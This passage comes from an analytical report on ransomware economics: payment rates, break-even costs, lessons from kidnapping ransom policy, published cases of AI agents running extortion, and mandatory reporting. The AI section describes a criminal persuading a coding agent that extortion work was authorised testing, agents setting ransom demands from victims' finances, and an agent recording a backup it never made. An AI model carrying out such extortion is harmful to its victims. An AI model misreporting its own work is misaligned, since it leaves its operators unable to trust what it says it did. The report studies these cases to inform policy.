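The $20,000 is an assumption, but $400,000 was the median payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026. The average was $1,025,278, which would lower the break-even rate to about 2%. A large group can rely on the average because it will occasionally collect a huge payment. An affiliate who attacks a dozen organisations a year may never collect one, so the median is a better guide to what he can expect. He also has to give the group a share of each ransom, and if he keeps 80%, his break-even rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

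Smaller victims pay much less. The firm Chainalysis, which traces ransoms through public cryptocurrency records, found a median payment of nearly $60,000 in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. At that price, a $20,000 attack breaks even only if one in three victims pays. If one in five pays, an attack has to cost less than $12,000 to make a profit, so criminals who still go after small companies have presumably found cheaper ways to attack them.

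Better security, like refusing to pay, can make attacks unprofitable. If it doubled the cost of an attempt to $40,000, the break-even rate would double to 10%. Cheaper attacks lower that rate, which matters more once AI does much of the attacker's work.

### Payment rates and revenue

Payment rates have fallen a long way. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, a review of cases handled by Coveware, which Veeam owns, puts the average rate at 77% in 2019, 49% in 2021, 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. Veeam's edition for the second quarter of 2026 and Coveware's latest report give the recent quarters:

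| Coveware payment rate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| 2025 | 27% | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 2026 | 23% | 19% | just over 20% | |

Coveware treats the small rise in its clients' payment rate in the third quarter of 2026 as ordinary variation. Its clients are not a representative sample of victims, but another response firm, GuidePoint, had a similar rate that quarter. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that just under 21% of GuidePoint's 29 negotiation clients paid, or about six, compared with nine of 18 a year earlier. These numbers are too small to show much more than the direction of the change.

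Surveys of victims whose files were encrypted show no such fall. In 2026 Sophos found that 48% had paid, in line with its four-year average of about half. Part of the decline Coveware reports may therefore come from a shift toward data-only extortion, whose victims pay less often.

Total ransom payments have hardly fallen. Chainalysis first counted $813 million in ransoms for 2024 and later raised the figure to $892 million as it linked more payments to criminals. Its first count for 2025 was $820 million, which it expected to grow to about $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The widely reported 8% drop compares the first count for 2025 with the revised count for 2024. The first counts rose 1% between the two years, and if the 2025 figure reaches $900 million, it will slightly exceed the revised 2024 figure.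 In November, *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) still cited the 8% drop.

### Counting attacks

Most counts of attacks come from the sites where criminals name their victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) reports 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024, a record 2,416 in the last quarter of 2025, and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another record, 2,830, in the third quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports counts of 2,760 from GuidePoint and 2,627 from the research site Comparitech. Growth was slower in the first half of 2026, when the security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks, 6% more than a year earlier, according to *35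 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (Inside IT, 2026).

These counts are biased because groups mostly list victims who refuse to pay, so the lists grow when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Coveware's payment rate fell from 28% to about 20% between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. If groups listed every victim who refused and none who paid, that fall would have raised the share of victims listed from 72% to about 80%, making the lists about 11% longer with no change in attacks. But Check Point's count nearly tripled, so under this assumption attacks rose to about 2.6 times their earlier number.

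Chainalysis's payment rates lead to a different conclusion. Computing reports them as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025. If the payment rate really fell from 63.8% to 28.8% that year, the share of victims on the lists would have almost doubled, so the true number of attacks would have fallen by about a quarter. The same calculation with Coveware's yearly averages gives a rise in attacks of about 38%.

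The rise is more likely. Neither Coveware nor Sophos recorded anything like Chainalysis's sudden drop, and Coveware knows directly which of its clients paid. But the size of the increase is uncertain, because groups exaggerate and repost old victims, and because a leak site may list only a fraction of a group's victims, as the seizure of Hive's servers showed.

### How attacks can rise while fewer victims pay

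An attacker's income per victim depends on both the share of victims who pay and the size of the payments. At the start of 2019, 85% of Coveware's clients paid an average of $12,762, or about $10,800 per victim. In the third quarter of 2026, about 20% paid an average of $1,025,278, or roughly $205,000 per victim. Using the median payment instead gives $80,000, still seven times the 2019 figure. Some of the increase may reflect larger clients, but extortion became far more profitable while the payment rate fell by three-quarters, so this period can't show what happens when the income from an attack falls.

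The year 2025 is a better test. Revenue was flat and claimed attacks rose by half, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Criminals still attacked more, probably because attacks remained profitable on average. If the second half of the year matched the first in Bitdefender's count, groups claimed about 8,800 attacks in 2025. The 28.8% of victims who paid mostly didn't appear on the leak sites, and including them brings the total to about 12,300. The $820 million in payments reported by Chainalysis then comes to about $67,000 per victim, more than three times the assumed cost of $20,000 per attack.

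A falling payment rate can lead to more attacks if it stays above break-even. With a ransom of $400,000 and a cost of $20,000 per attack, an affiliate makes an average profit of $92,000 per victim when 28% pay and $60,000 when 20% do. He then needs 53% more victims to keep the same income. Some criminals will look for other work instead, so the number of attacks depends on which response is more common.

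New groups can also enter the business while each existing group earns less. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that more brands than before claimed victims, and that the ten largest accounted for less than half of the activity. A newcomer considers only whether its next attack will be profitable, not whether crowding lowers other groups' income.

The cost of an attempt can also fall. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between expensive attacks on chosen large companies and cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized ones. Akira, which carries out the cheaper kind, used one software flaw to attack a record number of victims in July and August 2025. Its demands were lower, but its victims paid more often than average.

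Cl0p's mass thefts, each through a flaw in one widely used product, show how far volume can make up for refusals. Coveware estimates the results:

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Payment rate | Payers implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
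| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The payment rate in the MOVEit campaign was a tenth of the 2021 rate, but at least twice as many victims paid. The exploit for the Accellion flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If the MOVEit exploit cost $300,000, that would be $120 for each of 2,500 victims. At a 2.5% payment rate, an average ransom of $4,800 would have covered that cost, not counting the criminals' time.

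The failure of the Cleo campaign evidently wasn't enough to stop Cl0p, which went on to steal data from users of Oracle's business software in 2025. Coveware counts only its own clients, so some Cleo victims may have paid. Cl0p may also have expected the Oracle data to be more valuable, which it was, though few victims replied. If criminals judge the payment rate by their own recent cases, attacks will fall some time after payments do.

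Criminals may also change their methods. Coveware expects some groups to return to encryption, which puts more pressure on victims, and to find other ways to make money from network access. Fewer payments for stolen data could then lead to fewer thefts but more shutdowns, with the total number of attacks unchanged.

There might have been even more attacks if the share of victims who paid had stayed at 77%. Estimating that would require comparing places or sectors where payments fell with similar ones where they didn't. The few existing ransomware payment bans are interesting because they could allow such a comparison. Governments have been arguing about the same problem in kidnapping for much longer.

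### Concessions to kidnappers

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups according to how often they gave in to terrorists. They modelled kidnappings as random events with an average rate, looked for moments when that rate changed, and estimated how it responded when terrorists won concessions. Depending on the group of countries, they estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

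The result supports the claim that payment encourages the crime. But concessions were not assigned at random. If a terrorist group takes over a region full of foreign aid workers, it will kidnap more of them and also win more concessions, even if the first success did not cause the next kidnapping. The model can account for sudden changes in the overall rate but may not fully separate them from the effect of concessions. Concessions also include things other than money, such as prisoner releases.

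By contrast, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, published by the American think tank New America in January 2017, found no clear evidence that the American policy of refusing concessions led kidnappers to target Americans less often. The United Kingdom also refuses to make concessions, while several European governments are known to pay, though they deny it. Peter Bergen, Christopher Mellon and David Sterman compiled public records on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001.

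They did find that Americans fared much worse once captured. Of the American hostages, 43% had died, were still in captivity or were unaccounted for, more than twice the rate for the average Western hostage. PBS reports that Americans made up just under a fifth of the cases but 41 of the 90 hostages killed. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union and 25% of their American hostages, according to WFDD, an American public radio station.

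Bergen said in a CBS interview, excerpted in New America's *Should the U.S. Government Pay Ransom Money?* (2017), that kidnappers don't necessarily know a victim's nationality when they strike. If so, refusing to pay might not protect a country's citizens from capture. French and American citizens would run the same risk, and their governments' different ransom policies would affect them only after they were taken.

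The study can't show whether kidnappers avoid Americans, because a database of hostages doesn't record how many Americans, French and Germans were in dangerous places to begin with. *Don’t Change the “No-Ransom” Policy* (2017), a commentary on a Duke University site, argues that the study "misses the point" because the danger lies in terrorists learning that a country as rich as the United States would pay enormous ransoms. Kidnappings that happened while the United States refused to pay can't show how many there would be if it paid.

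The two studies can both be right. Brandt and colleagues estimate how concessions affect later kidnappings, while New America compares countries that refuse with countries that pay. If kidnappers seize whoever they can and sort the hostages afterwards, payments by some governments would raise the risk for everyone, and a country that refused alone would get little protection. Extortion groups that collect access in bulk work similarly. But they can find out which country a company is in before they make a demand, so a national policy could still influence which victims they pursue.

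### Italy's frozen assets

Italy tried to stop families from paying ransoms with Law 82 of 15 March 1991, which allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's immediate family. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* describes the reasoning as putting the good of society ahead of the fate of the individual hostage, which is a harsh form of the collective action argument.

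Kidnapping for ransom did almost disappear from Italy, but most of the decline came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) used Interior Ministry records and earlier studies to count 511 kidnappings between 1974 and 1984, an average of 46 a year, and 102 between 1985 and 1994, about ten a year. The law came late in the second period, so it can't explain a fall of nearly four-fifths that had already happened, though it may have helped end the remaining kidnappings.

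Barbieri and Mete treat the asset freeze as one part of the explanation, and give more weight to political pressure over the hostages' lives and to the behaviour of the police and other agencies. They also discuss the drug trade, which offered the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, more money at less risk. In the attacker's condition, better opportunities elsewhere raise the cost of every attempt, because the criminal gives up what he could have earned instead. Kidnapping could therefore have become less attractive even if families had gone on paying as before.

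Some families still paid. Kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days, cut off part of both his ears and demanded 10 billion lire. They collected five billion despite the law, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. His case and another led the Green senator Luigi Manconi to propose making ransom payments legal again. Families that evade the freeze have good reason to hide it from the police, so official records after 1991 probably understate how often families paid.

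Detotto (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, accepts that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings, but warns that it could also affect how long captors hold their hostages and how many hostages die. Harsher penalties can have similar side effects. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied how changes in Italian penalties affected killings in kidnappings between 1960 and 2012, and found support for the idea that a heavy sentence for kidnapping leaves the kidnapper with less to lose by killing the hostage.

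### How far data resembles a hostage

Becker's Hospital Review summarises an opinion piece that applies the argument against paying for hostages to stolen data. The comparison works best for encrypted files, because a company that gets a working key recovers its files, as a family recovers its relative. Paying over stolen data gets a victim only a promise from the attackers, so the victim gives up less by refusing.

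Refusing to pay also usually has milder consequences when criminals hold data than when they hold people. Of the 654 Italian kidnappings whose outcome Barbieri and Mete recorded, 79 ended in the hostage's death. A leak can ruin a business or expose patients, and an attack that shuts down a hospital can endanger lives, but most companies that refuse to pay recover. A policy of refusing ransoms is therefore easier to sustain for data than for people.

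Some of the terrorists in the kidnapping studies wanted publicity or the release of prisoners, and they killed hostages to make a point. Most extortion groups want money, so lower payments should influence them more. Italy's kidnappers are the better comparison in this respect.

The biggest difference is that each kidnapping takes more effort and risk. A kidnapper has to seize someone in person, hide and guard them for weeks or months, and risk arrest in the country where the crime takes place. Ransomware groups often work from abroad, and in the third quarter of 2026 they named as many victims every day and a half as Italian kidnappers seized in an average year at their peak. The less effort and risk an attempt involves, the lower the payment rate has to fall before criminals give up. A drop in payments large enough to end kidnapping might therefore leave most digital extortion profitable.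 Brandt and colleagues' estimates are evidence that payments encourage more attacks, but they don't show how many attacks a given fall in ransom payments would prevent.

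## What changes when AI runs the extortion

AI agents can do much of the work that extortion still requires. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next, without a person approving each step. In AI-run extortion, an agent carries out most of the steps, whether or not a person chose the target. Investigators have published only a handful of cases and sometimes disagree about how much of the work the AI did.

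Surveys produce far larger numbers because they count any use of AI. In Semperis' 2026 survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals, 84% of victims reported that attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). In Proofpoint's survey, 65% of affected organisations thought AI had made the attack more effective, and only 9% saw no sign of AI. Many of these answers may refer to a convincing phishing email, and few victims can tell whether a person or a model wrote one.

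*3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's study for the security company Bitdefender, separates three kinds of attack. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malicious software. In an AI-assisted attack, people build the tools and use a model to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the only kind that can amount to AI-run extortion, the model works inside the victim's network, choosing commands and reacting to the results.

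### One criminal and 17 organisations

The first detailed case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data but encrypted nothing, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, occasionally more.

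The criminal gave the agent standing instructions and falsely told it that the work was authorised security testing. The agent searched for weak systems, helped break into them and sorted what it found. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. Its ransom notes quoted each victim's figures and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

Anthropic published reconstructed samples of this work. One is a "profit plan" targeting an organisation that depends on donors. Its options are to extort the organisation, sell the data, threaten individual donors, or do all three, pursuing the organisation and its donors at the same time. In another sample, a ransom note, the criminal promises to destroy the data and prove it. Under the combined plan, paying for that promise could not have protected donors whom the criminal was already threatening.

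Anthropic does not report whether any victim paid. Its records are good evidence of what the agent did, but the company may not have seen what happened after the ransom notes went out.

### An agent that kept no key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Sysdig calls the operator JadePuffer. The agent got into a server through a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than a year earlier, in April 2025. From there it attacked a second server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, the settings that the victim's other software needed to run. It then deleted the originals and several databases, and left a ransom note.

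Sysdig's main evidence that a model did the work is the agent's speed. After one failed login, it found the cause and issued a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. Its code also contained long explanations of each step, which people rarely write for commands they will use once.

Payment could not have recovered the records. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it, so even the operator could not have decrypted them. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions and passed on every deposit immediately. Sysdig cannot tell whether the operator controls the wallet or the agent copied the address from its training data, in which case a stranger would receive the money.

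The agent's code also described the deleted data as already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that the agent had copied anything.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the same operator returned to the first server about three weeks later through the same flaw. This time the agent brought a program built to target the files of AI models, which Sysdig estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. The program protects its keys in the conventional way, so the operator should be able to unlock the files. The first server was probably a decoy for studying attackers, since Sysdig had planted text on it for an intruder to read.

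### A British school estate

In September 2026, an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM attacked a school estate in the UK. The attacker stole financial data, according to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026). *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack reached three networks.

Bitdefender suspected that the attacker was using an AI model because of the timing of the commands. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed nothing or rewritten the whole command. New tasks took minutes to begin. Baciu reads this as a person choosing each step while a model handled the retries. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and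 the schools' network. The case is borderline and may not count as AI-run extortion.

### ShinyHunters and stolen AI accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which involved suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a payment.

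The affiliates also stole companies' keys to AI services and used them to run their own attacks through the victims' accounts. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

A different criminal, a Russian speaker, sought the largest sum in Anthropic's report. After taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, the criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either from the victim or from buyers. Anthropic does not report that AI set this price. The criminal later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one successful method with small changes.

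Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and it chose these cases because they were unusual. None of the extortion cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

### Who chooses the target

In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who objects to reports that treat the JadePuffer agent as if it had acted alone. Walton argues that a person directed it, and that the person seems to have been an amateur who did not make sure the key was saved. He thinks agents are not yet choosing victims on their own and that the people behind them can still be held responsible.

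Sysdig confirmed to the trade press that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers, according to ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026). Anthropic also found that people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data in its cases. But a person can choose targets very loosely. The criminal in the 2025 campaign picked victims from the results of automated scans, and the JadePuffer agent decided which databases to destroy and noted which were the most valuable.

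Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, objects that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the phishing, impersonation and password theft that come first. Proofpoint sells protection against those methods, and it finished its survey in April 2026, before the JadePuffer attack. Still, he is probably right about most attacks so far. If AI mainly helps criminals get in, it will change the number and cost of attacks more than it changes what victims receive when they pay.

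The table separates what investigators have seen from what so far rests on reasoning.

| Possible effect of AI | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper attempts | Thefts within hours; attacks run on stolen AI accounts | The saving per attempt; more attacks as a result |
| More operators with no reputation to protect | Two operators with no known group behind them | That such operators will become common |
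| Better pricing | One campaign that set demands from stolen accounts | That victims pay more |
| Cheap return visits | One return within three weeks, with no payment | More reinfection among victims in general |
| Payments that buy nothing | One attack that kept no key; one faulty encryption program | How often this happens |

### Cheaper attempts

If each attempt costs $20,000, as assumed earlier, and the ransom is $400,000, attackers break even when 5% of attempts end in payment. If AI agents cut the cost to $2,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.5%. Nobody has measured either cost, but the calculation shows how strongly the break-even rate depends on the cost of an attempt.

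The effect is greatest for small victims. The security company ZeroFox describes a group called FunkSec, which used AI to help write its ransomware, claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024 and asked for only about $10,000 on average. By contrast, the response firm S-RM reported an average ransom of $296,000 in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

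| Ransom | Break-even rate at $20,000 per attempt | Break-even rate at $2,000 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 (Coveware median, third quarter of 2026) | 5% | 0.5% |
| $296,000 (S-RM average, 2025) | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| $60,000 (Chainalysis median, 2025) | 33% | 3.3% |
| $10,000 (FunkSec's average demand) | Never | 20% |

A criminal who spends $20,000 on each attack to collect a $10,000 ransom loses money even if every victim pays. If each attack costs $2,000, he breaks even when one victim in five pays, which is about the current rate among Coveware's clients. Cheaper attacks could therefore make targets of many small organisations that previously couldn't pay enough to be worth attacking.

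A tenfold saving requires every part of the cost to fall, and AI may reduce only some of them. Suppose the $20,000 consists of $8,000 for the criminals' time, $4,000 for access and $8,000 for failed break-ins and the risk of arrest. If an AI agent does nine-tenths of the criminals' work and the other costs stay the same, the total falls to $12,800 and the break-even rate to 3.2%.

There is some evidence that the other costs are falling too. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate automatically searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, and used a second automated process to collect stolen access tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub. These two processes supplied the credentials for most of the affiliate's confirmed break-ins. Running the agent on a stolen AI account costs almost nothing, as Clark points out, and the activity appears to come from the account's owner. But a criminal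 who relies on a commercial model gives its developer a chance to notice and cut off access, as Anthropic did in these cases.

Faster attacks may also fail less often. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24, who warns that agents could compress hours of an expert's work into minutes and leave defenders less time to respond. Suppose defenders now stop four in ten attacks before the criminals can make a demand, and faster attacks cut that to two in ten. The cost per demand would fall by a quarter, from $20,000 to $15,000, even if each break-in cost as much as before.

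At today's payment rates, the money AI saves on each attack matters less than the number of attacks it lets one person carry out. If 20% of victims pay $400,000, cutting the cost of an attack from $20,000 to $2,000 raises the average profit per victim only from $60,000 to $78,000. But the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 case reached 17 organisations in about a month, a pace of roughly 200 a year, while an affiliate working by hand might manage a dozen a year.

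Few criminals would keep going at a payment rate as low as 0.5%. Someone who attacked 204 organisations a year at that rate would expect one payment and have about a one-in-three chance of getting none. A gang with savings could wait for a payment, but a person living on the proceeds would probably want a much higher rate.

Automation lowers the cost of reaching victims but doesn't make them more willing to pay. Coveware's *Mass data exfiltration campaigns lose their edge in Q4 2025* concludes that reaching hundreds of victims through one flaw no longer guarantees hundreds of payments, because companies have become more confident about managing a leak without negotiating.

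The main consequence for policy is that many more victims would have to refuse to pay. In the earlier example of 10,000 attacks a year and 2,000 payers, a break-even rate of 0.5% lowers the threshold from 500 payers to 50, so more than 1,950 of the 2,000 would have to refuse, instead of more than 1,500.

None of this has shown up clearly in the number of attacks. Leak-site counts reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, but they were already rising steeply in 2025, and no count separates AI-run attacks from others. As of August 2026, ZeroFox had seen chatbots for criminals and stolen AI accounts on sale, but no ready-made agent that could carry out a whole attack. It expects new methods to take 12 to 18 months to spread widely among affiliates. If the JadePuffer attack was the starting point, that would be between mid-2027 and early 2028. Double extortion spread at a similar speed.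 One group introduced it in late 2019, and at least 15 ransomware families were using it by the end of 2020.

### Operators with no name to protect

An AI agent lets a person attempt extortion without joining a group, and so without a group's reputation. ZeroFox predicts that the next fully automated attacks will come from unknown or poorly regarded criminals. Groups such as Qilin and Akira have more to lose, because their income depends on victims believing that payment will produce a working key. ZeroFox expects them to automate parts of an attack first and keep people in charge of the rest. It also warns that claims of "confirmed AI agent integration" by established groups come from marketing material and fail when checked.

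The evidence so far is mixed on whether these attackers have links to known extortion groups. Anthropic names no group behind the criminal in its 2025 case, and JadePuffer had no leak site and used an email address unknown to investigators. But the school attacker worked with 3AM, and Anthropic suspects ShinyHunters affiliates in its later cases.

The type of extortion may explain the difference. ZeroFox's argument is about decryption keys that fail, and a group that only steals data has no keys. Its agent might lose some of the stolen files, but victims would never learn about it. Groups like ShinyHunters can therefore automate more of the work with less risk to their reputation. The school attacker avoided the problem by locking the files with 3AM's own encryption program and using the agent, if there was one, for work inside the network.

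AI could make it cheaper for criminals to keep their promise to unlock files, but more tempting to break the other kind of promise. In the earlier example based on Cartwright and Cartwright's model, helping a payer unlock its files cost the criminal €1,000, and he had reason to be honest as long as he valued income from the next victim at more than about 4% of the same income now. If an AI agent provided that help for €100, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%.

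A criminal who keeps his promise about stolen data gives up what he could have earned from the files. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that AI can sort stolen data in hours, which used to take ransomware groups weeks. If better sorting raised the value of the copy from €10,000 to €30,000, the threshold would rise from about 31% to 63%. A criminal who expects to be in business for years would still meet it, but one who takes a new name for each campaign would not.

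Some evidence also suggests that criminals store data for further use. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters clusters kept collections of stolen files for each victim and ran a searchable store of stolen databases for reuse and sale. It does not report whether any of those victims had paid.

### Setting the price

The 2025 campaign is direct evidence that an agent can read a victim's accounts and choose a demand to match. Criminals previously got this kind of information from people like Angelo Martino, who sold them his clients' negotiating positions. An agent can search the stolen files for a cash balance or insurance policy without bribing anyone. It will learn less about how much the victim trusts a promise to delete the data, which can be the biggest factor in the most a victim should pay.

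Better pricing can raise a criminal's income while lowering the average ransom. Suppose a small company would pay at most $50,000 and a large one at most $900,000. If a criminal asks both for $500,000, only the large company pays. If he reads their accounts and asks for $45,000 and $800,000, both pay. His income rises from $500,000 to $845,000, while the average payment falls from $500,000 to $422,500.

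For this reason, the overall figures can't show whether AI pricing works. Sophos (2026) reports that the median demand has fallen by 65% over two years and the median payment by 62%. Both declines would be expected if criminals had started charging smaller victims realistic prices, but also if victims had become better at refusing. If realistic pricing were the cause, the payment rate should rise. Coveware's average fell from 30% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, while S-RM's rose from 14% to 24%, so the two firms' data support opposite conclusions.

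Using AI to extort individuals could change the economics of extortion more than using it to read victims' accounts. Suppose a charity has 5,000 donors, and an agent writes to each of them, quoting their records and asking for $500. If 1% pay, the criminal earns $25,000 for almost no extra work. A person would be unlikely to write 5,000 tailored letters. Anthropic found the option of extorting individuals in a criminal's plan but does not report that the criminal carried it out.

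Investigators do not describe an agent negotiating with a victim in any of these cases. In a separate project that Sophos disclosed in June 2026, criminals used AI agents to develop ransomware that security products would miss, but people still ran the attacks and the negotiations, according to ZeroFox.

### Coming back to the same victim

JadePuffer's return is the only documented repeat attack among these cases, and no one had paid a ransom. The operator came back because the same flaw was still open, as the "flag" explanation from burglary research predicts. If Sysdig's server was a decoy, the company had left it open on purpose, but the operator apparently didn't know that.

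Criminals also use automation to keep their access. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new accounts and keys inside victims' systems so they could still get in after passwords were changed. In another case in Anthropic's report, a political activist who made no financial demand tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the activist back in. An extortionist could do the same to a victim who refuses to pay and relies on backups.

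If checking an old victim takes almost no effort, a criminal does not need a list of payers. He can have an AI agent test every organisation he has ever broken into and see which are still vulnerable. Repeat attacks would then become more common among both payers and refusers, and paying would make less relative difference to a victim's risk. Suppose 9% of refusers and 11% of payers would suffer a new attack within two years, and automated checks add ten percentage points to each rate. The rates become 19% and 21%, and the ratio of payers' risk to refusers' risk falls from 1.22 to 1.11.

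Agents could also make a list of payers more useful to extortionists. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking spies whose agents kept stolen passwords and target lists from one session to the next. An extortion group that kept payment records in the same way could base a new demand on what the victim had paid before, though no investigator has reported this.

Re-extortion is easier to automate than reinfection, because the criminal already has the files. A group about to close could have an AI agent search its stored data, pick out the most damaging documents for each past payer and send hundreds of tailored demands in a day. If people had to read the files, the group would have time to send only a few. This too is an inference, and it applies only if the group kept the copies, as LockBit did.

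### When payment can buy nothing

Other ransomware has had errors like JadePuffer's lost key. ZeroFox cites reports that in Sicarii, a ransomware program from 2026, AI introduced a fault that made files unrecoverable even with a key. FunkSec, by contrast, handled its keys so carelessly that the security company Avast could release a free tool to unlock the files. Victims who had already paid could have recovered their files without paying.

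Paying is worth less as such errors become more likely. The food distributor without backups should pay at most $522,000 if there is a 9% chance that the key is useless, and at most $276,000 if the chance is 50%. In the JadePuffer attack, the limit would have been zero.

Before paying, a victim can check that the criminal has the key by asking him to unlock a sample file. JadePuffer's operator could not have passed that test. The test may not reveal a program that damages only some files, since the criminal can choose a file he knows will unlock.

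The test would not have revealed a wrong payment address either. If the address in JadePuffer's note belonged to a stranger, the operator would not have known that the victim had paid and might have kept demanding money. The victim would have seen this as re-extortion, although the operator had broken no promise.

Agents can also give their operators false information. JadePuffer's agent recorded that it had backed up the data, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. An operator who trusted that record might have threatened to publish files he didn't have, believing he had them. An agent told to delete a payer's data could also report success without having deleted it. LockBit's affiliates promised deletion without knowing that the group kept the files, and a person who leaves the work to an agent may not know whether the files were deleted either.

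These errors may not last. The first JadePuffer attack left the victim with no way to recover the records, but within about three weeks the operator had a program that handled its keys properly. ZeroFox expects careless newcomers to cause most of the visible failures, because capable groups will keep their agents private until the agents work. The published cases probably make AI-run extortion look less reliable than it is.

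## What mandatory reporting should collect

The published cases of AI-run extortion come from a few companies that chose which ones to describe, and most figures on repeat attacks come from surveys that security companies commissioned. Governments could gather better evidence by requiring victims to report attacks. Australia already requires this, and the United States and the UK plan to, but their rules concentrate on the first days or weeks after an attack. Months or years later, attackers may break in again or go back on a promise to delete stolen data.

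### Attacks, payments and plans to pay

Incident reporting is a legal duty to tell the authorities about an attack, whether or not the victim pays. Payment reporting is a separate duty to tell them after paying a ransom. A government can also require victims to give notice before they pay, so that officials have a chance to stop the payment.

Prompt reports of attacks can protect other organisations. In August 2025, evidence from several victims of the Akira group pointed to a known flaw in SonicWall equipment. *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, then identified about 40 Australian organisations that might be vulnerable and published an alert. The ASD says the attacks declined afterwards, though Akira's campaign was at its height that summer and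 might have declined anyway.

Payment reports record how much the criminals receive and how, which helps investigators trace the money. The reports don't cover victims who refuse to pay, so on their own they can't show whether payers fare better or worse.

Only a notice before payment can change the victim's decision. British officials first wanted victims to obtain a licence to pay. In 2025 the government committed to a "payment prevention regime", in which victims outside the payment ban would have declared that they intended to pay, and officials could have blocked payments that broke sanctions law. Martin reports that neither the December 2026 announcement nor the minister's statement to Parliament mentioned the scheme. The scheme would have been hard to run at the speed of a negotiation. Ransom notes often set deadlines of a few days, and a factory losing £100,000 a day would lose £300,000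 during a three-day wait.

The scheme might also have produced unusually good evidence on whether paying invites repeat attacks, because researchers could have compared victims who paid with victims whose payments officials blocked. Blocked victims are more like payers than victims who chose not to pay are, since many of them would also have lacked usable backups. Officials would have blocked their payments because of who the criminals were, not because of the victims' security. The comparison would still be imperfect, because sanctioned groups may treat victims differently from other groups, and there might have been very few blocked payments to study.

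### The rules so far

| | Australia | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 30 May 2025 | Final rule under White House review | Announced 3 December 2026, not yet law |
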